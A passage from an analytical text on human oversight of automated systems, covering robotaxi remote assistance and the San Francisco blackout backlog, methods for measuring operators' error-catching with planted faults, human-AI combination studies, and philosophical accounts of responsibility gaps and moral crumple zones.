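The case also shows a limit on the vehicle's ability to reject a wrong answer. If an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist and the car can wait. But the Waymo in Austin had requested an answer because its software had low confidence in its own assessment of the bus, so it had little basis for rejecting a wrong one. The developer could treat the two possible answers differently, for example by requiring a second assistant to confirm any "No" about a school bus. This would occasionally make a car wait longer behind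 an ordinary bus, but that delay matters much less than the risk of driving past children.

### How many assistants a fleet needs

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple estimate in 2003 for people who control several robots. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work without attention, and *interaction time* is how long a person then spends on it. *Fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can serve:

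fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 taxis, each taxi requests help once every two hours, and each request takes an assistant 90 seconds. In two hours, or 7,200 seconds, one assistant can handle 7,200 / 90 = 80 requests, one from each of 80 taxis. The fleet therefore keeps 1,000 / 80 = 12.5 assistants busy on average.

Thirteen assistants would still be too few, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. The fleet sends 500 requests an hour, and each assistant can answer 40. The waiting times below assume that requests arrive at random and that some take much longer than others:

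| Assistants on duty | Capacity per hour | Share of requests that wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 520 | 85% | About 2.5 minutes |
| 15 | 600 | 40% | 14 seconds |
| 18 | 720 | 10% | 2 seconds |

With 15 assistants, a sixth of the paid time goes unused, but removing two of them would make the average wait about ten times as long.

Waymo said in a February 2026 letter that it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles for each assistant, or fewer if some are parked or charging. Outsiders can't tell whether this is enough assistants without knowing how often the cars request help, and Markey's office found that all seven companies refused to disclose that. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests would mean little because its cars resolve the vast majority themselves before an assistant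 answers. It could avoid this problem by publishing the number of requests that a person had to answer and how long the slowest ones took.

### When many vehicles request help at once

The staffing table assumes that taxis request help independently of one another. If so, the fleet would nearly always make between 450 and 550 requests an hour, which 15 assistants could handle. But the requests are no longer independent when an event affects the whole city.

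If requests rise tenfold, 5,000 arrive each hour and the assistants answer 600, so the backlog grows by 4,400 an hour. If waiting taxis stand still and send no new requests, the growth soon slows. About 630 of the 1,000 taxis are waiting after 15 minutes, and the number levels off near 880, with an average wait of almost an hour and a half. After requests return to normal, the assistants need more than three hours to clear the queue. To keep up with the surge, the company would need at least 125 assistants instead of 15.

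San Francisco had a surge of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a PG&E substation cut electricity to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many requested confirmation within a short time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited at junctions for a response.

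Waymo (2026) gave fuller figures in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Lights had begun to fail around noon without causing notable problems for the cars. Requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

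SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops rather than vehicles. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the filing doesn't show how many cars were waiting for an assistant. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car manually. SFCTA also says at least three Waymos obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

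The surge also slowed Waymo's telephone line for police and firefighters. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency department called the line 31 times, and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. One event can therefore delay both the assistant who could free a car and the dispatcher who could send someone to move it.

Some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrived might not have cleared a street. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that the company might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each vehicle as independent. Extra assistants can't help a car whose request never reaches them, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks.

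Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, as calling the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo could have suspended the service sooner. But the instruction to request confirmation was also part of the system's design, and by Waymo's account it dated from the company's early deployment, when it had far fewer cars. The burden of asking had since risen sharply, but the referral rule's threshold had stayed the same.

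Companies can prepare for surges in several ways. According to its letter, Zoox watches how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, which limits the number that can get stuck. Aurora requires that its lorries remain safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. A taxi in a crowded street may have nowhere to pull over, so it also needs a rule for what to do at a junction when nobody answers.

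### From an exception to a changed rule

An assistant's answer gets one vehicle moving, and a record of the case may help the company's vehicles handle similar situations without assistance. A useful record includes what the cameras showed, the vehicle's request or proposal, the assistant's answer and how long it took, what the vehicle did next, and the outcome.

Several companies already reuse such records. Motional's letter says that the paths its assistants have reviewed, together with data from the vehicle, can become training examples that reduce the need for help. May Mobility looks for requests that an assistant could have handled better and turns them into simulations to train its staff.

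The record must include the outcome, because an assistant's answer can be wrong. If a developer had added the "No" from Austin to the training data without checking it, the software would have learned that it need not wait for a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. Labelling the case again from the recording, as an annotator would, takes a few minutes and prevents one person's mistake from reaching every car in the fleet.

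Requests that a car resolves by itself are also worth keeping, because if the assistant's answer arrives after the car has chosen, the developer can compare the two. Frequent agreement suggests that the threshold for asking is too cautious. When they differ, a reviewer can find out which was right, and the results provide the error rates needed for the referral rule.

The dark traffic lights led Waymo to change its rule. The company told the commission that it can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests for remote assistance. It also said that a sudden rise in these requests sets off an internal alert. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo director saying that in a regionwide outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights.

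This rule should prevent a similar backlog, but it also removes a human check from thousands of crossings when pedestrians and other drivers are behaving unpredictably. The 7,000 crossings in December are only partial evidence that the check is unnecessary, since people had confirmed some of them. After later blackouts, Waymo could test the rule more directly by having assistants review a sample of the unassisted crossings, with no cars waiting for their answers.

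### What remains for the assistants

As developers automate more exceptions, the remaining ones become fewer and more difficult. Motional reports that in 2022 about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, such as something left in the lane. Its vehicles have since become better at changing lanes and getting round them, and the share has fallen to about 6%.

Percentages alone don't show how much work remains. As a rough calculation, suppose that the company once received 100 requests over a given distance, 90 about obstacles and 10 about everything else, and that the number of other requests hasn't changed. If obstacles now make up 6% of the total, there must be fewer than 1 obstacle request and about 11 requests in all. If an obstacle takes 30 seconds and any other request takes 3 minutes, the average request used to take 45 seconds and now takes almost 3 minutes.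 The assistants' working time has therefore fallen by only 60%, although the number of requests has fallen by 89%.

Assistants will probably also make more mistakes per request, because the easy requests are gone and the assistants get less practice, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. Waymo retrains and recertifies its assistants every six months and trains them on recordings of real events. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the company spreads to 15 US cities and beyond, its cars keep encountering situations they are not prepared to handle.

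Fewer requests per car also make it tempting to give each assistant more cars. Suppose better software cuts each taxi's requests to a tenth, and the company expands from 1,000 taxis to 10,000 with the same 15 assistants. On an ordinary day the assistants' workload is unchanged, because each taxi sends one request every 20 hours and the fleet still sends 500 an hour. But if a blackout makes every taxi request help five times an hour, as in the earlier surge, 15 assistants can keep only about 120 taxis moving, whatever the size of the fleet. The expansion therefore raises the number of taxis stuck in the streets from about 880 to about 9,880.

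## Measuring whether the operator reduces harm

To find out whether operators reduce harm, a deployer has to know which of their decisions were wrong and what would have happened if nobody had stepped in. A taxi company can easily count the requests its remote assistants answer, but the count doesn't show either of these things. The same problem arises with approvers and supervisors, because the software they use usually records little beyond what they did.

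### Why activity is poor evidence

Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 payments, of which 10 are faulty. One blocks the 10 faulty payments, while the other blocks 10 good ones and approves all the faulty ones. Both have an approval rate of 99% and an override count of 10.

Real override counts can be just as uninformative. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm gave the judges a risk score for each defendant and recommended release or detention. Some judges made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made worse ones, but both groups overrode it at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants.

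Operators can agree with a machine for reasons that have little to do with checking its recommendations. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive algorithmic recommendations. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. The results fit the idea that judges risk less blame for a mistake that the algorithm recommended. An operator who approves most of a machine's recommendations may likewise feel protected by its advice.

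Asking operators how confident they are doesn't reliably show whether they missed a defect. In the coding experiment with silent defects, most participants who missed one were confident in their solution.

### Finding the errors that operators miss

The most direct test is for the deployer to plant faulty cases in the operator's ordinary work, make sure they can do no harm, and count how many the operator stops. In one such test, paid testers of a coding agent had a 13.6% catch rate for planted commands.

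Planted faults only cover errors that somebody thought of. A *blind second review* can find others. A second person judges a random sample of cases, including approved ones, without seeing the first person's verdict. Suppose the first reviewer finds 60 real faults in the sample and the second finds 50, with 40 in common. The first reviewer caught 40 of the second's 50, or 80%. If the first reviewer also caught 80% of all the faults in the sample, the total is 75. The two reviewers found 70 between them, so they both missed about 5. The number they missed is probably higher, because reviewers tend to miss the same hard faults.

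Deployers can also trace errors back from the harm they caused. Breast cancer screening has done this for decades, using *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Peeters, Verbeek and colleagues (1989), in *The occurrence of interval cancers in the Nijmegen screening programme*, re-examined the X-ray images for 158 of them. Screening had missed 26% through human or technical error. Another 16% didn't show up on X-rays even at diagnosis, and 58% had left no suspect signs on the earlier images. Counting all 158 as screening errors would have overstated the number of errors almost fourfold.

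The result depends on what the reviewers count as an error. Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and Zappa (1995), in *The detectability of breast cancer by screening mammography*, classed 12% of 134 earlier negative results from Florence as screening errors, but found minimal signs of cancer in another 26%. Reviewers who know that a patient later fell ill may also see signs that nobody could fairly have been expected to notice at the time. Mixing in images from healthy patients helps guard against this.

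None of these tests shows whether the operator improves on the system running alone. To find out, a deployer can randomly choose which cases a human reviews, provided that errors in the unreviewed cases would be minor or reversible. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a related design in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the law left the final decision to a judge. They randomly chose the hearings in which the judge saw a risk tool's recommendation to require cash bail or to release the arrestee without a deposit.

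Studies of bail decisions face the *selective labels problem*, which is that nobody can observe how a person who had to post bail would have behaved without that condition. Researchers can address this by randomly choosing which cases the judge decides with recommendations. Suppose there are two random groups of 1,000 arrestees. Without recommendations, the judge releases 750 people without bail, and 600 of them stay out of trouble. With recommendations, the judge releases 760 without bail, and 610 stay out of trouble. The total number who would stay out of trouble if released without bail is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups. The judge with recommendations has therefore imposed unnecessary bail on about 10 fewer people, while 150 of those released without bail misbehave in each group.

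In the trial, the judge agreed with the tool about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but made just as many errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that if the court had simply followed the tool, it would have made more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and violent crime, and would have imposed more unnecessary bail.

### What the interventions are worth

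A reviewer can catch many faults and still do more harm than good by blocking too many acceptable decisions. The calculation is:

net benefit = harm prevented by correct interventions − harm caused by wrong interventions − cost of the operators

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 1% are faulty. The reviewers catch 60% of the 100 faulty decisions, and each catch saves £500. They also override 2% of the 9,900 good decisions, at a cost of £100 each, and their wages come to £5,000. The first row of the table gives the result, and the others change one or two of the assumptions:

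| Situation | Harm prevented | Harm from wrong overrides | Staff cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% caught, 2% wrongly overridden | £30,000 | £19,800 | £5,000 | £5,200 |
| 40% caught, 2% wrongly overridden | £20,000 | £19,800 | £5,000 | −£4,800 |
| 40% caught, 1% wrongly overridden | £20,000 | £9,900 | £5,000 | £5,100 |
| 60% caught, 2% wrongly overridden, half as many faults | £15,000 | £19,900 | £5,000 | −£9,900 |

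With 1% of decisions faulty and 2% of good ones overridden, review breaks even when the reviewers catch just under 50% of the faulty decisions. Wrong overrides cost about four times as much as wages, so a deployer should try to reduce them before cutting staff. The last row shows that review can stop being worthwhile because the system has improved, even if the reviewers work as well as before.

An average saving of £500 can hide a rare but costly error. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) recommends measures that include the expected cost of different errors, because a person who prevents a few very expensive ones may be worth keeping even if the machine is more accurate on average. Suppose one of the 100 faulty decisions would cost £50,000. Reviewers who catch 40% of every kind of fault would then produce an expected gain of £15,000. If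 they catch 40% of the ordinary faults but never the expensive one, they would produce a loss of £5,000. A test with only ordinary faults can't distinguish between these cases.

### How much a small test can show

Suppose the deployer plants 60 faults and the reviewers catch 45, or 75%. Another 60 faults would probably give a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that includes the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. One good method for catch rates is the Wilson interval:

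limits = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed catch rate, n is the number of planted faults, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.75 and n = 60, the limits are roughly 63% and 84%.

| Faults caught | Observed catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 45 of 60 | 75% | 63% to 84% |
| 450 of 600 | 75% | 71% to 78% |

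After a test with 20 faults, the deployer in the example could not tell whether the reviewers produce a loss of about £5,000 or a gain of about £14,000. If the reviewers catch 45 of 60 faults, the whole interval lies above the break-even point. The formula treats each fault as an independent trial, so it would understate the uncertainty if three reviewers saw 20 faults each and one was unusually careless.

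The interval also allows only for chance, not for differences between real and planted faults. If the reviewers' catch rate were 20 percentage points lower for real faults than for planted ones, the range would fall from 63% to 84% to 43% to 64%, and the review might be losing money.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports have long measured how well their security officers, or screeners, find threats in passengers' bags. Their X-ray machines use *threat image projection*, which adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. The system records whether the screener finds the threat and gives feedback. Under EU rules, many airports withdraw screeners who fall below a minimum score until they have had more training and passed a test.

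For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 of these images from a European airport. After a correction for how the researchers had picked the images, 34% looked unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others were in places where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with a threat among loose items in a tray, but 8% of those with a threat in a bag.

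Screeners at the airport caught 88% of the planted threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates the share of real threats they would catch, since unrealistic images should be easier to spot. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on planted threats also do better on a separate certification test. Placing more of the planted threats inside bags would make the images more realistic, but some should stay in trays, or screeners might stop looking there.

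Planted faults can also change how operators behave, since people need less evidence to report a fault when faults are more common. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) measured this effect at an urban hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 images with cancer and 50 without to normal breast screening, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later viewed the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal screening than in that session. A deployer who tests operators in a special session full of faults will therefore probably overestimate the share of faults they catch in everyday work.

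One response is to plant faults permanently, as airports do, so that operators always work under the conditions in which they are tested. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested this idea in the laboratory against the usual practice of having two people read each image. In one experiment, the planted cases made people more willing to report a tumour, but neither experiment gave convincing evidence that people became better at telling tumours from healthy tissue. Permanent planting may therefore help operators catch more faults but also lead to more false alarms, and the net-benefit calculation has to include both.

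Alternatively, the deployer can plant faults too rarely to change anyone's expectations. In the example with 10,000 decisions, planting 60 faults in one batch would raise the share of faulty cases from 1% to about 1.6%. Spreading them over ten batches would raise it to only about 1.06%, but the deployer would wait ten times as long for an answer.

### Comparisons with the better of the two

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The meta-analysis used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, adjusted for small samples.

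People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). A company that cared only about average performance in these tasks would have done better to let the stronger of the two work alone.

The result depended heavily on which was stronger. When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI system was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI system's own (g = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design:

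| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. If that is right, human approvers will contribute less as systems become better than them at the task, unless they have information that the system lacks.

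The kind of task also mattered. Choosing between fixed options led to losses (g = −0.27), while creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain (g = 0.19) that could not be distinguished from zero. More than 95% of the AI systems in the analysis gave input to a person who then made the final decision, so the findings are more relevant to approvers than to supervisors.

These experiments mostly predate today's language models, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall gain or loss. Newer evidence doesn't suggest the problem has gone away. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Results were better when the person and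 the AI handled different parts of the task. However, AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI alone.

Part of the loss may come from how researchers run the experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that a typical study gave people 30 cases, no practice and no information about which answers were right. Only 10 gave such outcome feedback. When people saw the AI system's explanations but got no feedback, the person and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people got both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the interval included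 zero. No study had varied the feedback, so the difference may have another cause.

### When overrides add errors

Angelova and colleagues measured the effect of the judges' overrides by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. This separated skill from leniency, since a strict judge sees less misconduct because fewer defendants go free. They used the nearly random assignment of judges to cases to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

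On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct before trial by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than they would have by overriding at random.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing about someone else's arrest for a serious violent crime. In a survey, they gave demographic factors such as race far more importance than the better judges did. The better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, which the algorithm didn't consider.

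In the Dane County trial, by contrast, the judge did better than the tool, but the two studies tested different algorithms and made different comparisons. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it, so following it would have led to more unnecessary bail. Angelova and colleagues removed that kind of difference by holding the release rate fixed. A deployer can't assume that either result will apply to its own operators. Evidence from outside the courts is also limited. Kaya and Bogers (2026) observe that few studies of hiring have compared the fairness of decisions by people, by algorithms and by both together.

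### What to change after a test

Retraining makes sense if some operators catch most of the planted faults while others with the same screen and workload catch few, because the weaker operators may be able to learn from the better ones. Angelova and colleagues suggest, for example, teaching judges to consider a defendant's financial resources when setting bail. If training doesn't help, the deployer can restrict the weakest operators' freedom to override, perhaps by requiring a second opinion.

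The deployer should retest operators with new faults and not conclude much from one bad score. An operator who catches 75% of faults on average has about a 10% chance of catching 12 or fewer out of 20. After a score that low, the same operator will probably do better on the next test even if the training had no effect.

If nearly everyone misses the same faults, the interface is a more likely cause. The deployer can show operators the missed cases again, mixed with good ones, with the full evidence and plenty of time. Those who now recognise the faults need a clearer display or fewer cases. Those who still can't may need training or better evidence. In terms of Gaube and colleagues' framework, this test separates signs that never reached the overseer from signs that the overseer misread. Berger and colleagues' findings give designers a reason to show operators the outcomes of their decisions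 as well as the machine's explanations.

Some faults remain hard to catch even then, because the harm comes too fast or the evidence isn't available in time. If they are also expensive, the deployer should narrow the system's authority. For example, if an agent sometimes pays a fraudulent invoice for £50,000, the deployer could cap its payments at £1,000. This prevents the largest losses even when the reviewer is inattentive.

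Removing the review step is reasonable if the step produces a loss at every plausible catch rate and attempts to improve it have failed. ZEW, a German economic research institute, argued in a 2023 policy brief on the EU's AI Act that nobody should rely on human oversight that fails such tests. But if the system is also too harmful to run without review, the deployer has to restrict or withdraw it.

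A deployer who removes the review step still needs to notice if the system gets worse. In the example, reviewing a decision costs 50p. Even at five times that price, carefully checking 200 random decisions in every 10,000 would cost only £500. The check should find about 2 faults while 1% of decisions are faulty, and about 10 if a bad update raises that to 5%.

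## When an operator can fairly be held responsible

Planted faults can show a deployer how often operators miss something, but not whether an operator who misses a fault is to blame. People also use the word "responsible" for several different things. Suppose a delivery robot stops behind a parked van and requests help. A remote assistant marks a path round the van, and the robot hits a cyclist coming the other way:

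- *Causing harm.* The assistant helped to cause the collision, because the robot would otherwise have stayed where it was.
- *Being blameworthy.* The assistant deserves blame only if they did something wrong. If the van hid the cyclist from every camera, they probably didn't.
- *Being liable.* The assistant's employer may have to compensate the cyclist, even if nobody did anything wrong.
- *Having to give an account.* The assistant owes investigators an explanation, whether or not the answer was reasonable.

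Some forms of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal link between a person and a harm, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so it is much closer to moral blame.

### What blame requires in each role

A person is normally to blame for a harm only if they knew of the danger or could reasonably have found out, could have acted otherwise, and had the authority to do so. Philosophers often group these into two conditions, which Kiener (2025) calls the epistemic condition and the control condition. Authority is part of control, but it deserves separate attention in a workplace because someone may see a danger and know how to stop the machine but not be allowed to.

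An annotator usually knows too little to be fairly held responsible for what a robot does. Someone who labels a crouching child as "other object" because the guideline has no better category can't foresee that a robot will fail to brake for a crouching child. They may not even know that the images are for a robot. The developer also decides whether to train on the label without checking it. Blame is fairer if an annotator labels images at random while knowing that they will train a pedestrian detector.

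A rater can see what they are choosing, but not what thousands of choices together will teach the system. A rater who knowingly prefers a dangerous answer can fairly be blamed. A rater who accepts a plausible false claim because the time limit allows no checking is less to blame, though not necessarily blameless, because they would lose pay by doing otherwise.

A supervisor who has the authority to step in but not the time could not have acted otherwise. Lapses of attention are harder to judge. Attention fades over a long watch, so a single miss after two hours without a break is weak evidence that the supervisor was careless and better evidence that the shift was badly planned.

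An approver can usually take as long as they like and can refuse, which makes blame easier to justify. The knowledge condition is still not met if the prompt doesn't show the harm, as when an attacker has tampered with a library that a routine command uses. If a plainly dangerous command arrives after 50 harmless ones, an approver can still be at fault for allowing it, even if most people would do the same. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved such commands, which is good evidence against the arrangement. Someone who had ten prompts to read that day has less of an excuse than someone who had 300.

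The remote assistant who gave the Waymo in Austin a wrong answer about a school bus had one narrow question to consider and could have answered either way. The assistant seems to meet every condition for blame if the video clearly showed the flashing lights, but may not meet the knowledge condition if the picture was poor. In both cases, the assistant had no authority over the rule that let the car proceed on one person's answer.

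### Matthias's responsibility gap

In each of these cases, someone else in the organisation may be to blame if the operator is not. The worry in *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) is that sometimes there may be nobody. The argument has five steps:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it.
2. Control requires being able to predict the machine's behaviour. Traditionally, the operating manual makes this possible. An operator who runs the machine as the manual specifies accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the specification.
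3. A machine that learns during operation changes its own behaviour, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do in a given situation. Mistakes are part of how it learns.
4. People can't supervise every such machine. Some have information that the operator lacks, some act too fast, and some would cost too much to watch.
5. Some harms therefore occur over which nobody had enough control, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.

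Matthias adds that society won't give up these machines, so it can't avoid the gap by banning them. One of his examples is a vehicle on Mars that records what each stretch of ground looked like and how hard it was to cross. It later uses this data to choose a route, and falls into a hole. The operator didn't command it to go there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle gathered the misleading data after landing.

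Having a person check each decision might close the responsibility gap, but Matthias rejects this for a program that diagnoses lung cancer because the program is meant for places with no experienced pathologist. If an expert were always available, he says, nobody would need the machine. He overlooks that a program can save an expert's time without replacing the expert, but his argument does apply to a driverless taxi fleet in which each assistant serves dozens of cars.

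The third step still applies when developers train a system, test it and release a fixed version, as many now do. A fixed version is hard to predict, because nobody can list in advance what a large neural network will do on every street.

The argument is weaker where it infers a lack of control from an unpredictable action. Matthias argues that statistics about a machine's reliability don't help decide who is responsible, because they can't guarantee that it won't make errors. But a deployer who knows that a robot misjudges one crossing in 1,000 can decide not to send it past a school, and not knowing which crossing will go wrong is a poor excuse for sending it. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without a proper warning, but treats this as a separate point, though it may be the main one for someone the machine has injured.

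### Replies to the gap

On this view, much of the responsibility passes to the people who designed the machine and chose where to use it. Kiener goes further, arguing that harm caused by AI creates an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible instead of none. This argument suits a robot fleet, where engineers, managers and safety staff all make decisions that affect the risk. It is less satisfying when each of them made a small, reasonable decision and the harm came from the combination. Many people may then share some responsibility for a death without anyone deserving blame in proportion to it.

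Another reply is that a person can accept responsibility in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin. That person knows the outcome is random, so they have to answer for it. A company director who releases an unpredictable agent is in a similar position. Accepting responsibility can determine who must explain a failure and who must pay for it. It is less clear that acceptance can make someone blameworthy for an outcome they couldn't foresee, and it means little if they had no real choice. For example, an assistant who has to tick "I accept responsibility" to start a shift gains no control over the cars by doing so.

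Others think the gap is smaller or less troubling than Matthias claims. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* rejects the assumption that technology creates one. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some gaps are welcome because machines can relieve people of part of the burden of choosing when every option is wrong in some way. This may comfort the person who would otherwise have to choose, but the victim's family still needs an explanation and perhaps money.

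Accidents without a culprit are also not new. Matthias himself says that nobody would be to blame if a technician lost an ordinary remote-controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Society shares such losses through taxes and insurance. Matthias discusses moral and legal responsibility together, but even if his argument is right about blame, it doesn't follow that nobody should have to pay or give an account.

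### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people can also place too much blame on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how people blame the nearest human operator for the failure of a system that the operator had limited control over. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

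One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was left, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. But the plant's managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners.

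Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the automation passed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. The nose rose so far that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus had already recognised the problem with the sensors and begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft.

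Elish describes several ways operators come to be blamed. Journalists need a cause within days, and the operator's actions are the easiest to see, while the design history takes months to uncover. Certification can also shift blame to the operator. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the required time to take over, but no certificate covers the interaction between pilot and autopilot, so if that interaction goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

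Within days of the fatal collision in Tempe in 2018, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver could face charges. Two months later, the NTSB said in its preliminary report that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's factory-fitted automatic braking was off while that software was driving.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. It indicated that it had delivered no dose when it had, so technicians could learn of the fault only if a patient complained of pain. The press blamed the computer, partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. This comparison supports Elish's account of how operators come to be blamed, but she chose a handful of famous accidents, covered mostly by the American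 press, and doesn't estimate how often operators are blamed unfairly. She also writes about how people perceive fault, not about who is legally liable.

### Neglecting an assigned duty

An operator with limited control can still fairly be held responsible for choosing to stop doing the job. Reports after the Tempe collision raised the question of whether the safety driver had been watching a video. Most people's attention would fade after an hour of staring at an empty road, but a driver can easily choose not to start a video.

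Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens but is responsible for having decided to drink before driving. They apply the same reasoning to pilots, who should check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let them do their duty. A pilot who skips the check and is later unable to override the collision-avoidance system may be responsible for the result. If the pilot did check, but an engineer or inspector had failed at their own task, that person may be responsible instead. Designers also have a duty to make such checks possible without unreasonable effort.

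An operator's neglect doesn't make others less responsible for what they did wrong. A company that switches off automatic braking and relies on one tired person is still responsible for that decision, even if the person was watching a video. It also matters whether an attentive driver could have prevented the fatal collision. If not, the distracted driver is still to blame for neglecting the job but is harder to blame for the death.

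### Meaningful human control

Blaming people fairly after an accident is less useful than arranging things so that someone has real control beforehand. Campaigners and diplomats have demanded "meaningful human control" over weapons for more than a decade, usually without a precise definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer one, based on a philosophical theory of when people control their own actions. Their definition has two necessary conditions:

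- *Tracking.* The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the facts were different in a way that mattered, its behaviour would be different too.
- *Tracing.* At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

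Good results alone don't prove tracking. An image program learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It did well until someone tested it on a husky in the snow, which it classified as a wolf.

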